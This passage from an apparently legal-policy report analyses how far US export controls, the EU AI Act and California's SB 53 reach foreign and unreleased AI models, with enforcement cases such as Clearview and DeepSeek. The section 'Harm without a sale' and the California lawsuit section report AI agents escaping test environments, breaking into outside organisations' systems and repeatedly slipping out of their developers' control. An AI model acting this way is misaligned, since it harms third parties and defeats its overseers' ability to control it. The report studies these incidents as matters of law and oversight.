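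Export law still mattered because it let the government act at once and without an AI safety statute. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

The trigger was also foreign access rather than the place of training. It applied when Anthropic gave a foreign person access, which is nearly the reverse of a market-placement trigger because the duty arises when a model leaves the home market instead of when it enters a foreign one. It included foreign employees, so it also covered part of Anthropic's internal use. But a foreign developer that serves its customers from abroad would normally avoid it. The federal system that followed in August also seems to concern release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name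 only", and Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the government has not published it, so even the list of covered models is unclear.

### Ways around chip controls

Chinese chips are the most direct alternative to American ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site in Horinger has about 103,000 H100 equivalents. At the 16-bit rate, that is enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about four weeks. Chinese developers remain at a disadvantage because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and frontier developers need many runs and experiments. But a duty that depends on American chips could not reach a model trained in Horinger.

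Developers can also rent chips through companies that hide the real customer. The November 2026 rule restricts remote access, but a provider has to know who is behind an account before it can refuse service. A shell company in a third country might rent 10,000 chips from each of three providers, none of which would see the full training run.

Smugglers have moved restricted chips through shell companies and false export papers, and US prosecutors have brought several cases. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would require them to move about 3,750 servers with eight chips each. That is difficult in one shipment but possible over many, and the servers can be reused for the next model. Location checks would help find chips that had moved, if the owner could not disable the checks.

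Falling computing requirements would weaken the control even if nobody evaded it. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 30,000 chips to train today would take about 1,100 after three years, and few suppliers would notice an order of that size. A government could lower its threshold, but it would then have to examine many more customers, most of them harmless.

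Developers that follow the leaders can reduce their computing needs further through distillation, which takes much less computation than the original developer used. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of distillation, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can also improve the model without repeating the large training run. Khawam (2026) accepts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once the weights are published, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

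Using export controls may also weaken them, because customers who fear losing access have a reason to choose models, and eventually chips, that Washington does not control. After the order to Anthropic, the leading Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering frontier capability without the risk of export controls, Lawfare reports. According to Just Security, export controls still impose meaningful costs and delays in chipmaking equipment but can no longer determine who leads in AI. This fits the evidence on evasion, which shows that the controls slow some developers down and raise their costs. Washington can therefore bargain with a data centre that wants American chips, but not with one that has given up on them.

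### When a duty needs control of chips

A jurisdiction can extend training duties beyond its borders without controlling computing power. The AI Act reaches D's training because D sells in Paris, and a duty tied to the developer's seat could apply to a Californian company's training in Texas.

The claim is much stronger for E, which the EU, California and New York cannot reach through its seat or its market. They would need cooperation from Malaysia or Singapore, or influence over a company E depends on, most obviously a chip supplier or cloud provider. So control of computing power is most useful against developers that a market-placement trigger misses, including those that never release their models.

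The EU's one strong position in the supply chain is through ASML. To use it to reach E, the EU would have to set a condition for the chipmaker that buys ASML's machine, which would pass it on to the chip's designer, then the data centre and finally E. The Dutch government would also have to agree, because national governments decide most export licences in the EU. EU export law has no close equivalent of the foreign direct product rule that would let the EU control the chips made with the machine.

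Another version of the US rule covers certain foreign chipmaking tools, including some European machines, if they are going to China and contain chips made with American technology, although it has exclusions.

Nvidia has its head office in California, but the state has no export policy of its own. The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and the federal government licenses chip exports. A state can put duties on data centres within its borders, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done for operators of computing clusters, but E can avoid those duties by training elsewhere. New York has no chip supplier as important as Nvidia.

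## Which models stay outside a market-based duty?

A market-placement trigger covers only models that developers offer in the territory. A developer can withhold a model from the EU, forbid its customers to bring it there, use it only inside the company, or give it to a few partners elsewhere. The AI Act treats these cases differently, and whether its duties apply is clear only when the developer simply withholds the model.

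### Models withheld from the EU

A developer that never supplies a model in the Union has no provider obligations for it, as with Developer E. The best evidence on how often large developers hold models back is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI. GovAI collected 375 large language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compared their availability in the EU and the UK with that in the United States, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

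The four companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of the releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK. That is about 41 and 26 releases, so GovAI's total of 68 cases seems to count a model twice if it came late to both markets. GovAI attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The main regulatory barrier was data protection law, especially its rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more difficulty than text models. Meta had the highest rates, with about 26 per cent of its releases late or missing in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK.

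GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, but its data could hardly have revealed such an effect. The Act's rules on general-purpose models have applied only since August 2025, so they were in force for just the last ten months of the eight-year period. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, after the data end. A developer worried mainly about fines had little reason to hold a model back before then, so a proper test needs data on releases after that date.

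The British figures offer slight evidence about the cause, because the UK has data protection law similar to the EU's but no AI Act. To explain the gap between 7 and 11 per cent, GovAI points to the EU's more aggressive enforcement of data protection law and its slower guidance on how that law applies to language models. This is more plausible than blaming the AI Act, since most of the period came before the Act's rules on models.

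GovAI calls its attributions tentative, and they depend on companies' public statements. A company whose launch is late for internal reasons may prefer to blame a regulator. Markeviciute reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that technology companies increasingly name EU rules, including the AI Act, as the main reason for late launches. The GovAI study also covers only four American companies, all of which want European customers, so it doesn't show how many developers, like E, never planned to sell in Europe.

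A late launch does not always keep a model outside the Act either. Anthropic released the web version of Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model, in the EU 71 days after the American release. But European businesses could use the model through its API from the same day as American ones. Under the Commission's guidelines, supplying a model through an API is enough to place it on the Union market. If the same thing happened now, Anthropic would have a provider's duties from the first day. The 11 per cent figure therefore probably overstates the share of models that would initially fall outside the Act.

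Delays have also become rarer. GovAI found none among the models that the four companies released publicly in the first five months of 2026, but it found several models that companies gave only to selected organisations, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber. GovAI adds that American national security concerns may now do more than European regulation to keep frontier models out of Europe, citing the June 2026 export order that made Anthropic withdraw two models.

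### Models excluded by contract

Paragraphs 57 to 59 of the European Commission's guidelines cover models that reach the Union through other companies' products. A developer that supplies a model to a company in the Union is the provider of the model, and the company that builds it into a product is the provider of the resulting AI system. The developer is also the model's provider when it supplies a company elsewhere that then sells such a product in the Union, unless the developer has excluded distribution and use in the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must cover systems that others intend to sell in the Union. If it does, the company that brought the product to the Union becomes the provider of the model as well as the system.

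The Act still applies to a model even when an exclusion clause exempts its developer. The Commission says it wants every general-purpose model used in the Union to comply.

The company that inherits the duties will find them hard to perform. Suppose E's contract with its Tokyo customer forbids European use, and the customer sells its app in France anyway. The customer becomes the provider of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It has to document how E trained the model and assess systemic risk over a lifecycle that began with E's pre-training run in Malaysia. It can't do much of this without E's records, and E has no reason to hand them over because it prohibited the sale, so in practice the rule probably works more as a ban on the app than as a transfer of duties.

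The rule also fits the Act's text poorly. Article 3(3) requires a provider to have developed the model or had it developed, but the Tokyo company only bought access to a finished one. If the Court of Justice read the definition strictly, a model could enter Europe inside a product with no provider to owe the duties for models. The Commission's default rule has the opposite weakness, because it makes E responsible for a European sale that someone else made. Both readings are understandable attempts to close a gap in the Act, but the guidelines can't bind the court.

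Meta's licence for Llama 4, a family of models released for download in 2025, shows how much the wording of an exclusion matters. It grants no rights in the multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) to people living in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. But this restriction does not apply to end users of products that contain the models, so an American company can build Llama 4 into an app and sell the app in France. The Commission expects an exclusion to cover this route, so Meta would probably remain the provider.

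The Chinese company Tencent has used stricter terms for several of its Hunyuan models. Those licences apply worldwide except in the EU, the UK and South Korea, and forbid anyone to use the models or their outputs outside the licensed territory. A Japanese company that sold a Hunyuan-based app in France would break the licence. These terms are much closer to the clear exclusion the Commission describes.

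Neither licence can stop a download. Once the weights are in a public repository, anyone in Europe can copy them unless the repository blocks European visitors. The Commission counts a first upload to a public repository "for direct download on the Union market" as placing the model on that market. Arguably, any repository open to Europeans meets this description, whatever the licence terms are.

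The developer's best reply is that Article 3(10) covers only supply meant for distribution or use on the Union market. The Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on product law, similarly counts a supply only when the product is "intended for end use on the Union market". *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes this passage when discussing how to read the Act. A licence that forbids European use is good evidence of the developer's intent, but it would be weaker evidence if the developer also published instructions in German for German businesses, or knew that thousands of Europeans were using the model and did nothing. The guidelines require the exclusion to be clear but don't mention technical blocks or enforcement, so we don't know how much a developer must do beyond writing the clause.

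A licence that excludes Europeans also disqualifies a model from the open-source exemption, which frees providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative. The Commission accepts a licence as free and open-source only if anyone may obtain and use the model, and it does not allow access checks that unfairly discriminate by country of origin. If a court later decided that the model was on the Union market after all, its developer would owe the full set of duties.

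The table applies the guidelines to E's model.

| How the model reaches France | Provider of the model |
|---|---|
| A Tokyo company builds it into an app and sells the app there. E's contract does not mention Europe. | E |
| The same company sells the same app, but E's contract clearly excludes the Union, including products meant for it. | The Tokyo company |
| E posts the weights for anyone to download, with no territorial limit. | E |
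| E posts the weights under a licence that excludes the Union, and a French company builds them into a product. | The French company, if the licence alone is a sufficient exclusion |
| E posts the weights under the same licence, and a French company uploads an unchanged copy for others. | Possibly nobody |

No rule covers the last case. Paragraph 59 concerns companies that build a model into a system, but this company passes on the model alone. It did not develop the model, and the Act has no distributor role for models.

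E also has more control if it offers only an API, because it can suspend the Tokyo company's account the same day it learns of the French app. If E has released downloadable weights, it can only sue, and the copies will keep working in the meantime.

### Models used only inside the company

An internal model has no customers, so a market-placement trigger would seem not to cover it. California and New York attach some duties directly to internal use. The AI Act's articles on models do not mention internal use, and the main guidance on it is in recital 97.

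According to that recital, the duties for models should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and the use does not affect the rights of natural persons. The Commission has turned these conditions into a rule about placing on the market, so internal use that fails either one counts as placement.

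Suppose Developer D keeps a second model in Singapore and never sells it. If that model screens every request from D's users in Paris for signs of abuse, the Commission would probably treat it as placed on the Union market, because D could hardly run its European service without it. The same is true if D uses the model to choose between applicants for a job in Dublin, because this affects the applicants' rights. If the model only drafts minutes for D's managers, it stays outside the duty.

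AI research is harder to classify. The second model might write most of the code D uses to train its next commercial model. D could do that work more slowly without it, so the model may not be strictly essential to anything D sells. That argument becomes less convincing as D relies more on the model for work its engineers could no longer do in time. The Act doesn't define "essential", and its drafters probably didn't have this use in mind.

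Pistillo, a researcher at the safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out the arguments for and against covering internal use. The arguments for coverage mostly concern AI systems rather than models. The Act applies to a system once someone puts it into service, which Article 3(11) defines to include supplying it "for own use in the Union". The Act also applies to deployers in the Union, meaning anyone there who uses a system under their own authority. That could include a foreign developer's staff in Dublin who use an internal coding tool. The clause on outputs used in the Union might also cover a developer that runs an internal research system abroad and sends the results to colleagues in Europe.

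The text is less favourable for models. Article 2(1)(a) applies to those who place general-purpose models on the market and does not mention putting them into service. Article 3(63) excludes from the definition models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Pistillo offers three replies:

- "Commercial activity" could include using a model in the developer's own business. He doubts this reading himself, because it would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.
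- Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Developers rarely use a bare model. They connect it to tools, code and computers, and the result is a system.
- Excluding internal models would have a perverse result. The Act would apply to internal systems containing weak, specialised models but not to those containing the most capable general-purpose ones.

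Pistillo finds the integration argument more persuasive than the one about commercial activity. But if every model in an internal system were on the market, the same recital's exemption for internal use would cover almost nothing. The recital's two sentences are easier to reconcile if integration counts as placement except when the use is purely internal and meets both conditions. On that reading, the argument covers only the cases the Commission already includes. The point about perverse results is a good reason to amend the Act, though a court may not think it can make that change itself.

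Covering the system but not the model would do little to reduce catastrophic risk. The Act's strictest rules for systems apply to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, while the duty to assess risks such as loss of control or large cyberattacks falls on model providers.

Even Pistillo's broader reading requires some link to the Union. It could cover an American company whose engineers in Dublin use an internal model, but it would not cover E if E's staff used a model in Singapore and kept the results there.

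### The research exemptions

A developer that lost the argument about placement could still rely on two research exemptions. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems built specifically for scientific research and used for that "sole purpose". Article 2(8) excludes testing and development before a model is on the market or a system is in service.

Pistillo reads the research exemption in Article 2(6) narrowly, even though much of AI companies' internal work is research. A general-purpose model rarely has research as its sole purpose, and a company that uses one for research usually uses it for office work too. Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which gets only the temporary protection of Article 2(8).

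The Act doesn't explain where scientific research ends, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals law. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product and process research has no such limit and can extend to full-scale production. For AI, the scientific category would include a small model that researchers train to deceive so they can study deception in a closed environment. A model that helps to build its developer's next product would be product-oriented, even if it involves a lot of science.

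The comparison is helpful but loose, because REACH can set a threshold by weight and the AI Act has no corresponding quantity. A laboratory can also contain a chemical in ways that may not work for software with internet access. A company could also point out that the EU's data protection regulation describes scientific research broadly and includes privately funded work. Pistillo acknowledges this alternative in a note.

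Article 2(8) exempts work done before internal use begins, but it's hard to say when testing becomes use. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. Staff surely spent some of that time testing the model and probably spent some using it for ordinary work. Pistillo reads the exemption as ending when the company puts the system into service for its own staff, though on the narrower reading of recital 97 it may continue until the first customer gets access. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, agrees with Pistillo at least that companies can't assume in-house models are out of scope.

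### Harm without a sale

These distinctions matter because an unreleased model could cause a catastrophe. A thief could steal its weights, or it could act against its developer's wishes while it has access to the developer's computers. Pistillo also describes the concern that internal models will increasingly design and train their successors, so that capabilities grow faster than people can check them. The models that do this work are often the company's most capable, and may be better than anything on sale.

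Several developers had smaller accidents of this kind in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) recounts a Euronews report that an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, according to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026). The model had found information online and guessed credentials that it treated as part of the exercise.

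The harm in all these cases came from testing, which Article 2(8) excludes from the Act before a model is on the market. The Commission nevertheless asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. Bot Mutiny quotes an official who told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But in the official's view, the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which had affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

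Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing. He called it a stretch to say a developer puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, was more cautious, telling Soares that there is no clear consensus because the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market and putting them into service.

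If a model's escape is its only connection with the Union, Scannell has the better argument about the text. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and a developer whose model breaks out has not supplied it to anyone. Article 2 of the AI Act contains no general effects test for models. The official's reference to an impact on the market resembles EU competition law, which does reach foreign conduct through its effects.

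The Commission has a stronger argument when the escaped model is a version of one already on sale in Europe. If both versions come from the same pre-training run, they share one lifecycle under the guidelines, so a provider that sells version 1 in Paris must keep assessing the risks while it tests version 2 in California. This argument fails for an entirely new model, unless the developer later releases the model in the Union and the Commission can review how the developer handled the earlier testing. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that future incidents may escape the duty.

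Two other routes seem weaker. Article 2(8) does not protect testing in real-world conditions, but that exception is about tests that a developer means to carry out in the real world. An agent that escapes and reaches a real company has left a test that was meant to stay in the laboratory. The clause on outputs used in the Union covers only AI systems, and it would be odd to say that the victim of an attack "uses" the attacker's output.

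### Claude Mythos and selected partners

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to ICT Business' *Anthropic and EC Discuss AI Models*, Anthropic gave the model to a limited number of technology companies, including Amazon's cloud division, Apple, Nvidia and Google, and did not offer it to the public. The companies were to repair weaknesses before others could exploit them.

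The caution had some basis. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, reports Anthropic's statement that Mythos had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, and was the only model ever to complete all 32.

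European authorities did not have access to Anthropic's cybersecurity models. On 17 April the Commission said the models were not yet available in the EU, according to Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier nevertheless said there was an obligation to assess and reduce risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe".

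Regnier tied this duty to the code of practice for general-purpose models, which Anthropic had signed, though it sounds like a duty that applies even without a market. The code can't widen the Act's scope. His remark makes good sense for a model whose release is still undecided, because a developer that may sell in Europe has to begin its risk assessment during development. If Anthropic had firmly decided never to offer Mythos in the Union, the Act would support his remark much less, and the obligation would rest mainly on a voluntary commitment. CMS notes that signatories must complete a full risk assessment before they place a model on the EU market. That deadline doesn't apply to a model that is never placed there.

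LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told a European Parliament committee on 6 May that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction in August in order to operate in the EU. That is right about the company, which sells other models in Europe. But the Act attaches its duties to each model that a provider places on the market, so selling one Claude model does not by itself subject every other Claude model to those duties.

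A restricted release can still place a model on the market, because the Act doesn't require the supply to be public or paid for. One business customer in Munich with API access would be enough. Anthropic's first partners were mainly American, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, but companies such as Apple and Google have thousands of employees in Europe. If engineers in Dublin used Mythos to check their employer's code, the Commission could argue that Anthropic had supplied the model for use there. Anthropic could answer that it supplied an American company, and that the engineers' location did not make this a European release. Neither the Act nor the guidelines settle the point.

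CMS suggests that Anthropic could also rely on the exemption for research and testing before a model is placed on the market. That exemption doesn't seem to fit what the partners did. They used Mythos to find faults in their own products, which is closer to ordinary use than to testing the model. And if giving them access counted as supplying the model on the Union market, the exemption no longer applied.

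Suppose instead that nobody in the Union had access, and that someone elsewhere used Mythos to break into a hospital's computers in Milan. The law firm CMS considers it unclear whether the Act covers a model that its developer has blocked in the EU but that someone uses to hack systems there. It mentions the clause on outputs used in the Union as a possible basis. Applying that clause raises the same difficulties as in the case of an escaped agent, and it would not make Anthropic the provider of a model on the Union market. Other laws, such as those on computer crime, might apply to the attacker, but they would not have required Anthropic to assess the risk beforehand.

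The Commission tried to negotiate access. Reuters' *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says* (2026) reported on 4 May that Anthropic had briefed the Commission on the model's technical details. A week later, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a comparable model. By 1 June, the Commission was describing several productive meetings with Anthropic about access for EU bodies, according to Reuters' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic* (2026).

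The American export order then left the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, without access to the preview version, while some early testers, including the security company Dragos and the network company Cisco, kept theirs, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). ENISA eventually obtained the newer Mythos 5 and was testing it by 10 September, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

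By then the Commission had held its enforcement powers for more than a month, and Regnier had said in May that it would use them to get access if necessary. The case is still weak evidence that the Act reaches a model its developer keeps off the European market. The timing fits the view that the powers helped, but negotiations had begun long before August, and Washington had lifted its restrictions on 1 July.

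ENISA, an EU agency in Athens, was now using Mythos 5, and under the Act a supply can be free of charge. A broad reading of the Act could therefore make Anthropic the provider of a model on the Union market because it had let a public body examine it. A court could avoid that result by relying on the Act's requirement that a supply be "in the course of a commercial activity". It probably should, since developers would otherwise have a reason to refuse to let European authorities examine any model they didn't intend to sell.

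## Do foreign developers comply, and can they be made to?

Most of the large American developers have accepted the EU's rules, at least formally, and they would lose a lot of European business if they stopped. Regulators have much less power over a company with no assets or sales in their territory, and almost none over copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

### The Commission's powers

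The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on them since 2 August 2026. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business daily Yicai, the Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and demand access to it (Article 92), require corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101).

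The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A provider can also be fined for ignoring a request, answering it inaccurately or refusing access to a model. In serious cases, the office can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Developer D has revenue of $800 million, so its maximum fine, at 3 per cent, is $24 million. If a fifth of that revenue comes from the EU, losing the European market would cost D $160 million a year in revenue, more than six times the maximum fine, though D would also save the cost of serving those customers. Withdrawal is therefore a stronger threat than the fine.

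But D would have to carry out the withdrawal itself. If it refused, the Commission could fine it and collect the fine through a member state's courts, provided D had assets there, such as a bank account or money owed by customers.

It's also unclear what recalling a model would involve, because the definitions of recall and withdrawal in AGORA's text of the Act mention only AI systems. Recalling a system includes disabling its use. D could do something similar for a model by closing its API to European accounts, but a developer that has released downloadable weights could not.

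Providers of models that reached the Union market before 2 August 2025 generally have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. He says the office now expects providers to have drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the code of practice or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

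*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, describes two sets of questions, one about the safety of the most advanced models and the other about copyright and transparency. The second set was aimed especially at companies that had skipped voluntary talks with the office or had not published a summary of their training content. This suggests that some providers had ignored a duty for a year while the Commission had no power to fine them.

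Bot Mutiny reports that the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the escaped agents after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, it did not appear to have taken any of these steps or fined a model provider.

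Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and the office has described informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first step. Its evaluation unit is also small, with 36 staff, or roughly one for each company that received a request, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office depends heavily on what companies disclose. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. The office now also has channels for complaints from the public, businesses that build on models, and whistleblowers.

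### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California has to enforce SB 53 in court. The attorney general can bring a civil action, but the law gives private parties no general right to sue over violations, according to National Law Review.

In an early complaint in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. The dispute exposes a weakness in SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their safety frameworks but lets them write the text, so a developer can make violations harder to identify by keeping its framework vague.

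The July attack on Hugging Face seemed a more obvious case, but the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is probably because the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

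The attorney general opened an investigation anyway and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, and states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

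The suit relies on the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) lists the suit's claims and remedies, none of which come from SB 53. The state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, repayment of unlawful gains, and $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. Apparently, no one had sued under SB 53 itself by early December 2026.

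The state's lawsuit against OpenAI is poor evidence of reach over foreign developers, because the state sued in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its head office. Even so, the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A developer with its staff and files in Singapore could resist more easily.

California would have the most power over D within the state. If California won a judgment, a court could bar D from selling there or let the state collect money that Californian customers owed D. Collecting a penalty in Singapore would be much harder, since courts in common-law countries generally refuse to enforce foreign penal laws.

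### Clearview AI

Clearview AI is the best-known example of a company that European regulators have fined without being able to collect. The American company gathers photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. In 2022, the Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined it €20 million. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it had obeyed the first decision. The Dutch authority fined it another €30.5 million in 2024.

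These fines total €95.7 million, and Clearview appears to have paid none of them. It told the Dutch authority that it had no place of business and no customers in the EU. In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, because managers who travel to Europe may be easier to reach than the company's money. The Czech journalist Vlačihová writes in *60 miliard tváří* that Clearview is a test of Europe's tools for enforcing data protection law, and that the test is going badly.

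Clearview has fought the British fine of about £7.5 million in court. A tribunal ruled for it in 2023 because its customers were foreign police and security bodies, but a higher tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. The Court of Appeal began a three-day hearing on 19 October 2026. The campaign group Privacy International argues that serving foreign police forces does not exempt a company (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview maintains that its technology does not monitor anyone's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Presumably the company cannot easily tell which faces belong to people in Britain.

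The Clearview case is an imperfect comparison for the AI Act. European data protection law can apply to a foreign company that monitors people in Europe even if it sells nothing there, so it covered Clearview, which had no European sales to lose. A market-placement trigger covers fewer companies, but most of them have customers in the territory whom they want to keep.

Even companies with assets in Europe can be slow to pay. Ireland's data protection authority supervises many American technology companies that have their European headquarters there. It has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but collected barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court has to confirm each fine before it becomes payable, and appeals can take years. But if the courts uphold the fines, Ireland can collect from these companies, whereas the Dutch authority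 may never collect from Clearview.

### Pressure through other companies

A regulator that can't enforce the law against a developer may be able to act through a company the developer depends on, most obviously its authorised representative. The representative must keep the developer's documents available and cooperate with the AI Office. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must end its mandate and inform the office. But Article 101 fines apply to the developer, as the provider, so the representative mainly gives the Commission a contact address and documents, which don't help much if the developer stops cooperating.

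App stores have more influence over consumer products. If Apple and Google remove an app in France, most people there can no longer install it. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the Chinese developer DeepSeek's app to both companies as illegal content and asked them to decide whether to remove it. Removal can hurt a consumer chatbot, but it doesn't affect an API or a website.

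A cloud host can stop a service altogether, but only if the developer uses that host. D could avoid this by serving Paris from its own computers in Malaysia. If it sold its model through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud instead, the Commission could approach a large company with European assets, and that company might drop D's model to avoid trouble.

Business customers may matter most, because they have their own legal duties to meet and reputations to protect. A German insurer that builds a product on D's model needs D's documentation and doesn't want to rebuild the product if the model becomes unavailable. Its contract with D can require documentation and continued access, and let the insurer stop paying if D fails to provide them. This pressure doesn't require EU officials to act abroad, but it works only on developers that want such customers.

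### DeepSeek and open weights

DeepSeek's case shows the limits of these methods. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, reports that authorities in 13 jurisdictions investigated DeepSeek after it released its R1 model in January 2025. Italy banned the app within 72 hours, but people could still download the weights from Hugging Face and elsewhere. DeepSeek told the Italian data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it.

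DeepSeek later made a concession in a separate case. Italy's competition authority closed that case in January 2026 after the company agreed to warn users more clearly that its answers might be false. The commitment was easy to meet and did not require DeepSeek to change how it trained its models.

CEPS concludes that DeepSeek is not subject to European enforcement and that requiring an authorised representative achieves little once copies of the weights are circulating. The second conclusion is convincing, but the first is too strong because, as CEPS itself explains, the AI Act applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market. The Italian ban, moreover, relied on data protection law and came six months before the Act's duties for models began.

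R1 would not have been a good test of the strictest duties anyway. It builds on V3, which has 37 billion active parameters (the internal numbers it uses for each step) and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, by DeepSeek's account. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, V3's main training run used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Newer Chinese models may exceed that threshold.

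CEPS proposes imposing legal duties on the platforms that host model weights. This could work fairly well for ordinary businesses, which get models from well-known sites and would notice if a model disappeared. It would do little against determined users because, as CEPS acknowledges, files spread through mirrors and torrents (direct sharing between users' computers). A hosting duty could therefore reduce a developer's audience in Europe, which gives the developer some reason to comply, but it could not undo a dangerous release.

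Open weights also weaken the threat of losing the market. A developer that gives its model away may have no European revenue for a regulator to take, and its European users keep their copies.

### Who has signed and published what

The Commission published the code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but it is the most visible evidence of how developers responded. The table shows where each company stood when the Commission first listed the signatories in August 2025, along with its safety framework.

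| Developer | EU code of practice | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed in full | Responsible Scaling Policy, and a separate framework for SB 53 in December 2025 |
| Google | Signed in full | Frontier Safety Framework |
| OpenAI | Signed in full | Preparedness Framework |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter | Risk Management Framework |
| Meta | Refused | Frontier AI Framework |

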